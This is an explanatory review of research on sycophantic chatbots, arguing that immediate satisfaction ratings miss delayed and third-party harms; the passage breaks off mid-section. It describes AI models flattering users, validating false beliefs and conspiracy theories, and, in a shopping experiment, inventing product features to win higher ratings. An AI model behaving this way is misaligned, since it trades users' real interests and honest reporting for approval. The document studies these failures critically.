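# Delayed and third-party costs of sycophantic AI answers that satisfaction metrics miss

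## What do satisfaction metrics record, and what is said to escape them?

In work on AI, sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do this often enough that their makers now test for it. One common explanation is that these companies ask users what they like, train models partly on the replies, and use the same kind of data to decide which version to release. Critics object that a flattering answer can get a good rating before it does any harm, or can harm someone who never rates anything. The objection goes back to at least 2021, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), described sycophants as people out to make you "short-term happy" whatever the long-term consequences.

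### A false claim and a flattered person

Sycophancy covers at least two behaviours. One is agreement with a false claim, as when a user asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot confirms it (an example from Du, Xie and colleagues, *Alignment Without Understanding*, 2025). The other is validation of a person's actions or self-image, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) call social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In their example, a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot assures her that her actions make sense and were right for her. That reply contradicts what she wrote but still flatters her, so a test that checks only for agreement would not detect it.

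A developer can check the Sydney answer against an atlas, but there is no comparable reference for whether a woman treated her sister fairly. Cheng and colleagues point out that this makes social sycophancy hard for both users and developers to spot in a single exchange. Developers also have the most reason in these cases to fall back on asking people whether they liked the answer.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a definition of sycophancy that requires no factual error but excludes politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and appropriate empathy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, likewise counts only inappropriate agreement, so someone has to judge the user's claim before judging the reply. Other studies use the term more loosely, so percentages from different studies rarely measure quite the same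 thing. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that one research team changed its term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper.

### Who gives the ratings, and when

A satisfaction metric measures how much users like an answer or a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the ones the company checks shortly before a release: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. OpenAI collects them through A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a model and compare aggregate metrics.

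A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question. On Claude's website, the buttons are at the bottom of every response, so users can rate an answer as soon as they finish reading it. At that point they know their own situation, what the answer says and how it made them feel, but not whether the advice is good, unless they knew that already.

In a side-by-side comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. That person may not be a user with a real problem. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models, are real users. But in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the requests themselves. A crowdworker who prefers the bolder advice about someone else's marriage doesn't bear the consequences of following it.

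Thumbs ratings and side-by-side comparisons are both immediate ratings, which users give at the end of an answer or conversation, before its consequences are known. A hindsight rating evaluates the same advice after the user has learned how it turned out. None of the metrics on OpenAI's list is a hindsight rating.

Return visits come closest to capturing delayed effects, because days or weeks pass before the company counts them and the user may have learned something in between. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that returning shows the product is useful. The return visit is thus a surrogate, a quantity measured early to predict an outcome that comes too late to wait for. But it does not record why the user came back or how last week's advice turned out.

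### The resignation letter

Take an invented case. A woman has quarrelled with her manager over a cancelled holiday, and at eleven at night she writes a resignation letter that calls him a bully and a fraud. She has no other job to go to. She pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks whether to send it. The chatbot replies that the letter is brave and that she deserves to be heard. She feels better, clicks thumbs-up and goes to bed. (An honest answer might have told her that resigning was her decision, that the insults would cost her, and that the letter would keep until morning.)

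| What happens later | Who bears the cost | What a satisfaction metric could register |
|---|---|---|
| She sends the letter the next day | Nobody yet | Nothing: the thumbs-up is already in |
| Within a week she regrets it | The user | Perhaps fewer visits, if she blames the chatbot |
| Her manager gives a cold reference and another employer hires someone else | The user | Nothing: she gets a form rejection with no reason |
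| Her colleagues do her work for two months | The colleagues | Nothing: they had no part in the conversation |
| She goes back to the chatbot for help with applications | Nobody | A return visit, which counts in the model's favour |

The lost job is a delayed cost, a loss to the user that arises after she rates the answer. The colleagues' extra work is a third-party cost, a loss to someone other than the user. As the last row shows, the only record of these events in the company's data may be a favorable one.

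The case is invented but plausible. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a sample of a million conversations sought personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers. One of its examples of sycophancy is a model agreeing that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". An automated classifier detected sycophancy in only 9% of the guidance conversations, so most people who ask such a question get a more candid answer.

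Models differ widely in how often they reverse an answer when a user disagrees. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again with the user stating the opposite preference and adding no new argument. Across all topics, reversal rates ranged from about 5% to 56% depending on the model, and all eight closed commercial models were at or below 17.5%. On workplace topics, the models reversed their answers 32% of the time on average.

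### Three reasons for a miss

The simplest reason a rating omits a cost is that the cost has not happened yet. Users who rate an answer when they receive it can't report regret they only feel after acting on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a cluster of about 50 instances in which users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, some of them instantly. The researchers could detect this regret only because those users came back to the same conversation and complained, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message but didn't return. Asking users again later would help capture costs of this kind.

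Asking for a rating later doesn't capture a cost that the rater never learns about. The woman with the letter could rate the advice six months later and still call it good, because nobody told her about the phone call between her old manager and the employer who turned her down. Sharma and colleagues describe more serious cases, again about 50 of them, in which users came to believe conspiracy theories that the AI had validated, and acted on them. They lost money, damaged relationships and ran into legal trouble. Most went on believing the theories, so they would presumably still rate the AI's answers very highly in hindsight.

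The harm may also fall on someone other than the rater. The woman may know that her colleagues are working late because of her and feel that the department deserved it. Her rating can be fully informed and still leave out the harm to them. Du and colleagues observe that people often flatter one another in meetings or at social gatherings, where bystanders can ridicule the flattery, while a chatbot's flattery usually reaches only one person. Chatbots therefore lack this partial check. The woman's colleagues never see the answer that made them work late, so they could not complain about it even if a company gave them a way to do so.

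### The argument, and what would refute it

Put in order, the case against satisfaction metrics runs as follows.

1. Users rate sycophantic answers as well as honest ones, or better.
2. Much of the cost of those answers comes after the rating or falls on other people.
3. The ratings therefore omit that cost.
4. Developers rest their release decisions heavily on such ratings.
5. Release decisions are therefore biased towards sycophancy.

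Suppose that a more sycophantic version of a model gains *s* in ratings over an honest one and does extra harm *h* that the ratings don't capture. Suppose also, generously, that both can be measured on the same scale. A company that goes by ratings ships the sycophantic version whenever *s* is above zero. A company that counted everything would ship it only when *s* exceeded *h*, so relying on ratings leads to a mistaken release when *s* is between zero and *h*. If *s* is zero, the ratings neither encourage sycophancy nor discourage it. If users dislike flattery as soon as they see it, *s* is negative and a company that goes by ratings ships the honest version.

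Premise 1 is false if people rate sycophantic answers lower at the moment they read them. There is evidence that they don't, but it is patchier than usually presented. *PARROT* (2025), a sycophancy benchmark paper, reports an early estimate from roughly 15,000 comparisons, in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of winning by about 6%. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on real interpersonal conflicts, participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher than a comparison model's and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. However, the comparison model had instructions to treat the participants' conduct as unjustified, which is harsher than simply being honest.

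Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three datasets of human choices between answers to calculate how much more often people chose the more validating answer than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for validation was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. An automated grader marked some moral and interpersonal claims as invalid, and a defence of the resignation letter would fall roughly in this group. On these claims, people favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but favoured the less validating one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

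Arena voters choose for themselves, so they resemble users who click thumbs-up more than paid annotators do. Premise 1 therefore seems fairly likely to hold for the metrics companies collect, but it seems doubtful as a general claim about what people want. Even the Arena figure needs careful interpretation, because the two answers usually come from different models and differ in more than flattery.

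Actual thumbs ratings are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues found above-baseline thumbs-up rates in Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. This category overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same. However, Kelsey Piper, a journalist whom Fortune quoted on ChatGPT's flattery, guessed that users prefer flattering answers in a single side-by-side comparison but come to hate them once the flattery is everywhere.

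Premise 2 is a claim about consequences, so click counts cannot establish it. It would fail if a study that followed users for months found that sycophantic advice left them and the people around them no worse off than honest advice did. It would also fail if users mostly enjoyed the praise and then ignored it. The woman, for example, might sleep on the letter and delete it. Chat transcripts cannot settle this. Anthropic acknowledges that its own transcripts cannot show how people acted on the guidance, and suggests interviewing them afterwards.

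Premise 3 does not quite follow from 2, because a rating can reflect harm that has not happened yet if the rater foresees it. A user who expects an answer to get them into trouble can click thumbs-down immediately. Return visits could also fall after bad advice, and would then provide some of the missing information. Premise 3 would therefore be wrong if immediate ratings or return visits turned out to predict later outcomes well, including outcomes for other people. OpenAI seems to doubt that the ratings do. In August 2025 it wrote that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

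Premise 4 concerns what companies do, and the public evidence for it is direct but thin, since it covers one release by one company. OpenAI has conceded that it launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on the strength of positive user signals and despite its own testers' unease. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report the same from interviews with employees. Companies deciding whether to release an update weigh its measured gains against its measured losses, and OpenAI also considers expert testing, capability tests and safety checks. If a developer repeatedly withheld updates as too sycophantic even though users preferred them, that would refute the premise. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over behaviour problems, whatever the other metrics show. If it keeps that promise, premise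 4 will fit its current practice less well than its past practice.

Satisfaction metrics miss good outcomes as well as bad ones. The woman who sent the letter might find a better job by spring and be glad for years that she left, and no thumbs-up would record that either. Statement 5 therefore follows only if unrecorded harm outweighs unrecorded good by more for sycophantic answers than for honest ones, a premise the numbered list leaves out.

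## Do users still approve once they see how the advice turned out?

A user who tries to predict what harm an answer might do her has to rely partly on the answer itself. If a chatbot calls her resignation letter brave, sending it also seems safer, so she expects a better outcome when she rates the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) modeled this concern mathematically and then tested it on people shopping with a chatbot's help.

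### Foresight value and hindsight value

Their model has two phases. The user first talks to the AI, then acts and experiences the consequences, such as the television arriving or the new employer calling the old one for a reference. Her utility is the sum of how good or bad those consequences are for her, with later ones counting slightly less. The conversation has no value apart from its consequences. This is a strong assumption, since people do enjoy kind words, but it simplifies the argument.

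An immediate rating then has to be a forecast of that sum. Write *s* for the true state of the world, *z* for the user's state of mind once the conversation is over, and *EU*(*s*, *z*) for the utility she can expect if she is in state of mind *z* and the world is really in state *s*. The two values average the same quantity over different sets of possible worlds:

$$\text{foresight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

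$$\text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

The foresight value averages over the worlds the user thinks she might be in. Her belief *b* depends on *z*, which depends on what the chatbot told her. The hindsight value averages over *P*, which comes from outcomes that are either real or simulated without reference to the conversation. The chatbot's answer still affects the hindsight value, because *z* determines what she does next, but it can't change what the television can do.

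In one scenario from the researchers' simulated shop, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. A purchase scores 1 if it meets the requirement at the lowest available price and −1 if it fails the requirement, and buying nothing scores 0. After an honest answer the customer buys nothing, so the foresight value (the score she expects) and the hindsight value (the score she gets) are both 0. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings instead told her that two of the sets had 8K. Suppose she is 95% sure of that and buys the cheaper of the two. The foresight value is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, and the hindsight value is −1. Rewarding foresight therefore favours the false answer by 0.9, while rewarding hindsight favours the honest one by 1.

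A chatbot can learn to exaggerate without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that raters prefer. During training, the model produces many answers to similar questions, and some of them overstate what a shop offers by chance. Customers who read those answers expect more and rate them higher, so training makes such answers more common. True good news also raises expectations and earns the same reward, but once a model reports all the good news there is, it can raise its ratings further only by inventing more or leaving out the bad. This happens only if customers believe what they read. Someone who discounts everything a shop's chatbot tells her gets no extra hope from an exaggeration and doesn't rate the answer higher for it.

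Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how long to wait. If raters see *N* steps of consequences before comparing two answers, the comparison can be off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where *γ* is the weight that each step carries relative to the one before, and the *r* terms are the best and worst things that can happen in a single step. Take *γ* = 0.9 and a range of 1, so that at most 10 units are at stake in total. With no hindsight the error can be as large as 9 units, after ten steps it can be about 3, and after fifty it is below 0.05. Ordinary immediate feedback is the case *N* = 0. The proof assumes that raters accurately see the consequences in those *N* steps, and much of what follows turns on whether real users do.

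### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, as shop assistants. Both learned from pairs of conversations in which a judge, a larger language model standing in for a customer, had picked the more satisfactory one. For the first copy, the judge chose as soon as the conversations ended. For the second, the judge first saw a simulation of what the customer bought and whether it met the requirement. In a separate check on ten scenarios, with 30 people evaluating each, the judge's choice matched the majority's every time.

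Training on immediate ratings did roughly what the argument predicts. In one method, the model keeps generating new answers and adjusting them towards higher scores. After a sister model, Llama-2-7B, was trained this way, simulated customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71. The models in the human study were trained on a fixed set of comparisons instead. When Llama-2-7B was trained that way, ratings were almost as high and utility was −0.51, so the human study used the milder of the two methods.

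The 200 human participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for studies. Each took one of ten shopping scenarios, and in each scenario ten people used one model and ten used the other. Participants saw a requirement to meet and a list of products with their features hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature or the price, or say they were ready to decide. After choosing, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate is the share of buyers who returned it.

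| Measure | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on hindsight feedback | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 | Immediate, barely |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 | Hindsight |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 | Hindsight |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% | Hindsight |

The immediate-feedback model scores 0.05 points higher on the first measure. With about a hundred people rating each model and opinions this spread out, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 70% of the time. So the participants failed to tell the two models apart rather than preferring the misleading one, and a company with only these ratings would have had no reason to reject either.

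After customers saw the outcomes, they rated the hindsight model higher than the immediate-feedback model, reversing the earlier order, and the gap grew to more than a point on a five-point scale. The hindsight model's average hardly changed between the two ratings, which rules out the explanation that people simply give lower ratings when asked twice. Ratings of the immediate-feedback model also became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 0.94 to 1.55. Presumably the customers who had bought the wrong thing lowered their ratings sharply, while those who had been lucky or had bought nothing barely changed theirs.

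Of the four measures, true utility shows the worst result. People who consulted the immediate-feedback model scored below 0 on average, which is worse than the score of 0 they would have got by ignoring it and buying nothing.

The most telling evidence for premise 3, that immediate ratings omit the later cost, comes from a test not shown in the table. Liang and colleagues checked whether participants who gave higher immediate ratings also ended up with higher utility. The two were correlated for the hindsight model, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the immediate-feedback model (*p* = 0.47). A hundred people is too few to rule out a weak link, but the ratings seem to have carried little information about outcomes for the model whose outcomes were bad. So even if a company has shown on an honest model that its ratings are a good stand-in for later outcomes, it can't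 keep trusting them after training a new model to raise those ratings.

### From televisions to flattery

The 64% regret rate is not an estimate for any product, because the researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a tiny model by current standards, on a single narrow task with satisfaction as the only goal. Commercial chatbots also get training meant to keep them honest. The participants had little chance to notice false answers, because they chose questions from a short menu and got replies that the researchers had generated beforehand.

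Participants also had no money at stake. The televisions didn't exist, and each participant earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work, whatever she bought. It's hard to say in which direction real stakes would change the results. Someone who spent $1,400 of her own money would probably be angrier in hindsight, but she would also be more likely to look up the specifications before paying.

A bigger difficulty is that the model misstated facts about products and didn't flatter anyone. The experimenters assigned the requirement, so the participants had no self-image at stake. Whether a television has 8K resolution also has a definite answer, which the experimenters could reveal in one line. It is much harder to establish whether a woman was right to resign, because she will learn only some of the consequences, over several months, mixed up with everything else that happens to her. Pride may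 also lead her to read them favourably. Approval would therefore probably fall less, and more slowly, for social sycophancy than for invented product features.

Liang and colleagues tested their models on one measure of sycophancy, from the TrustLLM benchmark, that tracks how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change. Lower scores are better. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight 0.667. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts but are too small to rely on.

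### Thumbs-up on real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. This was not an experiment, but the users had real partners and employers. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the AI would distort the user's beliefs, that it would replace the user's value judgements with its own, and that it would lead the user into actions that don't fit their values. When the researchers compared the model's grades with human ones, more than 95% were within one level.

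The grades describe a risk, so a high grade doesn't mean that anything went wrong. Anthropic's summary of the study puts asking Claude "should I send this now?" near the mild end, in contrast to delegating all decisions. Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk to beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, often of the user's theory about what somebody else was thinking. Outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, users asked whether they were crazy to suspect surveillance, and the AI answered with words like "CONFIRMED".

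Severe cases are uncommon. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news report on the study, gives rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But risk varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which make up about 40% of all use.

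The approval ratings come from a separate, older dataset. Because ordinary Claude conversations are kept for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in risky conversations, for all three kinds of distortion and across topics.

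The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had materialised. Approval was well below the baseline when users had acted on the AI's advice or judgements in ways that didn't reflect their values, but above it when they had adopted a false belief.

Unlike the shopping experiment, in which people approved at first and changed their minds when the results came in, these two figures can't show how much acting on advice changes a user's approval. The classifier recognises a regretted action largely by the user's regret. A user who sent the AI's message and came back happy with the reply would mostly be left out of that group, so finding low approval among the rest is nearly circular. Sharma and colleagues themselves attribute the low approval to the expressions of regret. The adopted-belief group is biased towards high approval, because the signs of an adopted belief include phrases like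 "you've opened my eyes", which grateful people tend to write. The figures do indicate that some users whom an AI has misled go on approving of it, if the classifier is right about them.

Timing may also explain part of the higher approval. Risky conversations became more common during 2025, rising sharply around June. The thumbs-up rate across all conversations was also rising, from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Risky conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when users were giving more thumbs-up anyway, and comparing conversations within each topic doesn't correct for this. Timing is less likely to explain the low approval for regretted actions, because those also became more common over time and their approval was still below the baseline.

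The ratings also come from a self-selected minority of users, a thumbs-up in these data applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues' modest conclusion holds despite most of these limits: if users noticed and disliked these risks, the ratings should show it, and they don't.

The evidence that such approval goes on to shape models is weaker than the theory suggests. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers in training as a stand-in for human raters. Its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it did not measure satisfaction alone. The researchers used an AI to help write 360 artificial prompts, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and checked whether picking the highest-scoring answers increased distortion. Doing so neither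 increased nor reduced it. In one example, a user loses her nerve about texting a roommate over late bills. An answer that told her to send the text scored 1.03, while one that made a similar case and then asked what she was afraid of scored 0.63. In other cases, less distorting answers must have scored higher often enough to balance this out. In Liang and colleagues' shop, where the judge considered only satisfaction, training made matters much worse. Adding honesty to the training goals seems to remove most of the pressure towards distortion, though it doesn't seem to reduce distortion further.

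### Errors that users never discover

The users who kept their false beliefs are a bigger problem for hindsight ratings than the ones with regrets. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message in the AI's words gets a reply or gets blocked, often the same day. But a user who believes that her colleagues are coordinating against her may never see evidence that she would accept as disproof, so her rating may never fall.

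Liang and colleagues' own simulations produced a milder version of the problem. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two machines qualified, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight told her that the $950 machine was the only one. She bought it and got adjustable racks, so nothing in the outcome would prompt a complaint, although she had overpaid by $180. The researchers present this as a failure of their method and attribute it to the customer learning only about the item she buys. They also tried training that revealed everything about every product. That removes the problem in a simulated shop, but someone deciding whether to leave a job can't get full information about every option.

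How much this matters depends on how many people learn the outcome. In the human study, every buyer did. If only one participant in ten, picked at random, had learned it and the rest had kept their first rating, the harm to the buyers would have been the same. But the immediate-feedback model's average would have slipped from 3.74 to about 3.63, compared with 3.69 for the hindsight model. The hindsight model would have been ahead by a margin about as small as the original one and just as easy to attribute to chance.

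Users are also more likely to discover some errors than others. Hindsight ratings would catch advice that fails quickly and visibly, such as a message that ends a friendship the same day. They would be much less likely to catch flattering beliefs that nobody is in a position to test. A company that trained on these ratings could end up with a model that is careful about the first kind of error but as sycophantic as ever about the second, even though users would report little regret.

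For similar reasons, Sharma and colleagues treat their counts of realised harm as lower bounds. In the December sample, they found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of regretted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). They found no cases of distorted value judgements. Their method misses users who regret an action but never return to say so, and users who act against their own values without realising it. Because the researchers looked at conversations one at a time, they would also have missed a user who complained in a new chat without mentioning what had happened.

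Classifier errors could also inflate the counts. Adopted false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 2,100, so a false-positive rate of that size would account for all of them. Sharma and colleagues reduced this risk by looking for realised harm only in conversations already graded moderate or severe, but they warn that their classifiers sometimes misclassify conversations and that the rates aren't precise. The counts are lower bounds only if the classifier misses more cases than it wrongly flags. That seems very likely for regretted actions, which appear in the data only if the user comes back.

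## Do people act on the false beliefs and bad decisions an AI endorses?

A sycophantic answer does harm only if it makes a user surer of a mistake, and she then skips the checks that would have exposed it, acts on it, and loses something as a result. Researchers have run good experiments on confidence and on some kinds of decision, but have hardly studied whether people skip checks. Evidence of losses in people's own lives comes mostly from case reports and from the regretted messages in Claude's logs. No experiment seems to have followed the same people from a sycophantic answer to a real loss.

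### How agreement raises confidence

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly logical user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who doesn't know which of two claims is true. In each round, she tells the chatbot which claim she leans towards. The chatbot looks at a few relevant facts and reports one, and she revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random, and she assumes hers always does. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the view she has just expressed, and may make something up.

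Suppose the woman with the resignation letter wonders whether her manager cancelled her holiday out of spite. She thinks it's 50% likely, but in fact he was short of staff. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations the chatbot sees two facts per round. In her case, each fact points to spite with probability 60% if he is spiteful and 40% if he isn't. A report that points to spite therefore multiplies the odds of spite by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a report that points the other way divides them by 1.5. Suppose also that she raises the same suspicion 25 times. (In the original model she sometimes voices the opposite view, but keeping it fixed makes the sums shorter.)

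An impartial chatbot would report about 10 facts that point to spite and 15 that don't, which multiplies the odds of spite by 1.5⁻⁵, or about 0.13. A sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts supports her unless both facts point the other way, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It therefore supports her 16 times out of 25, which multiplies the odds by 1.5⁷, or about 17.

| Chatbot | Reports pointing to spite | Reports pointing away | Her final confidence that it was spite |
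|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 10 | 15 | 12% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 16 | 9 | 94% |
| Sycophantic, invents facts when needed | 25 | 0 | Over 99.9% |

The chatbot that invents facts would have given her 25 supporting reports whether or not the manager was spiteful, so she learns nothing from its replies. She gets some information from the truthful one but misreads it. If she knew how it chose its facts, she would give little weight to its support and more to the nine times it found nothing to support her. Under Bayes' rule, the same 25 reports would then lower her belief that the manager was spiteful from 50% to about 5%.

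Because real users don't know how a chatbot selects what it tells them, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has heard that chatbots can be sycophantic and tries to work out from the replies how sycophantic this one is. For each level of sycophancy, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false claim. When the chatbot could invent facts, unwarned users almost never became that sure if it was impartial, but they did in half the conversations if every reply was sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true facts and warning the user each made false certainty less common, but even together they didn't eliminate it. Warned users were misled more often by selected truths than by invented facts, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as sycophancy.

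For a hundred rounds, the simulated user has no other source of information, such as a friend's opinion or her manager's behavior the next day. The model therefore shows that a reasonable person could talk herself into a false belief this way, but not how often this happens.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved a related result for users choosing among any number of hypotheses. Write *d*₀ for what a user knows at the start and *d*₁ for an example that the chatbot picks to fit her current hypothesis. Averaged over users and examples, the probability of any hypothesis *h* stays where it was:

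$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The proof assumes that users adopt hypotheses in proportion to how plausible they are given *d*₀. Taken together, the examples the chatbot then gives exactly match what users already expected to see, so they can't shift the average belief. But each user sees only examples that fit her own hypothesis, so she becomes more confident in it. If 30% of users start with the right hypothesis, 30% have it at the end, and nearly everyone is more confident.

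### Guessing a rule from three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. If someone guessed "goes up by two", she would learn nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both her guess and the real rule. She could tell that her guess was wrong if she saw 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule. Participants made three guesses and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100.

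| Sequences the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the chatbot without special instructions found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only five points, while random sequences cut it by 57, so the ordinary chatbot mainly kept people from having doubts they should have had. Another group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically but given no instructions about choosing sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so the praise itself doesn't seem to have kept people from finding it.

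It's debatable whether the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that it may have interpreted a guess as a request for supporting examples. Participants also spent about five minutes on the puzzle, earned $1.10, and had no attachment to a theory about even numbers.

Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied opinions that people care about and found, according to Batista and Griffiths, that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterward. However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that these effects came from chatbots that the researchers had deliberately made sycophantic. Standard models had no effect on attitudes to the four divisive political issues in the study.

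Cheng and colleagues found something similar in an experiment on interpersonal conflicts. Participants who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1.1 points further in the right than those who used the comparison model, and said they were less willing to repair the relationship. But the comparison model tended to side against participants, and no group thought the conflict over without AI, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Both studies also measured only what people said they believed or intended, not what they did.

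### Checking and noticing

A person who feels sure has less reason to look something up or ask a friend. Du and colleagues suggest that constant validation encourages over-reliance and weakens independent judgement, but their paper is theoretical and they measured neither effect. In the closest experiment, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used two GPT-4.1 chatbots, one that endorsed mistaken ideas for one program and one that corrected them for the other.

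On a scale where 0% means no improvement and 100% means a fully repaired program, students averaged 49% with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Results with the sycophantic chatbot varied so widely (a standard deviation of 63 points) that some students must have made the program worse. Bo and colleagues also divided each session into stretches of work with a single goal. In 47% of the stretches with the sycophantic chatbot, students proposed a mistaken idea, the chatbot confirmed it, and the students acted on it. This happened in 3% of the stretches with the correcting chatbot.

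The students' beliefs changed less than their results. Before and after each session, they rated how sure they were of twelve statements about the program. The sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on how many statements they judged correctly, but it lowered their accuracy when the researchers weighted answers by confidence. This means the students were either surer of their wrong answers or less sure of their right ones. The effect appears to have been smaller among students who already used chatbots a lot.

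Despite the gap in results, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. As in the shopping experiment, the ratings didn't show which chatbot was better. Noshin and colleagues (2026), whose work Jiang and colleagues cite, also found that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. In several studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed it became more sceptical, but others accepted or even welcomed it.

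The gap between 5% and 49% probably exaggerates the harm an ordinary sycophantic assistant does. Another model, which had seen the solutions, gave both of Bo and colleagues' chatbots an analysis of each student's misconceptions. Most commercial chatbots have no such analysis, so they would correct fewer mistakes than the better of the two. The researchers also had students write down their theories before chatting. In pilot sessions, people who just asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both chatbots. A sycophantic assistant can endorse a mistaken theory only if the user reveals it, so someone who asks an open question is safer.

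Bo and colleagues measured a loss of performance, but only in a laboratory task lasting 10 to 15 minutes. They looked at whether students acted on bad advice, not whether they would have checked it elsewhere. The woman with the letter could ask a friend to read it before she sent it. We still don't know whether a flattering answer makes people less likely to do that.

### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence that people don't simply follow a sycophantic chatbot. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, investing money and working out a tax bill. Most of the decisions affected participants' earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes to one of two chatbots. One had instructions to behave like a normal consumer product,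 and the other had extra instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

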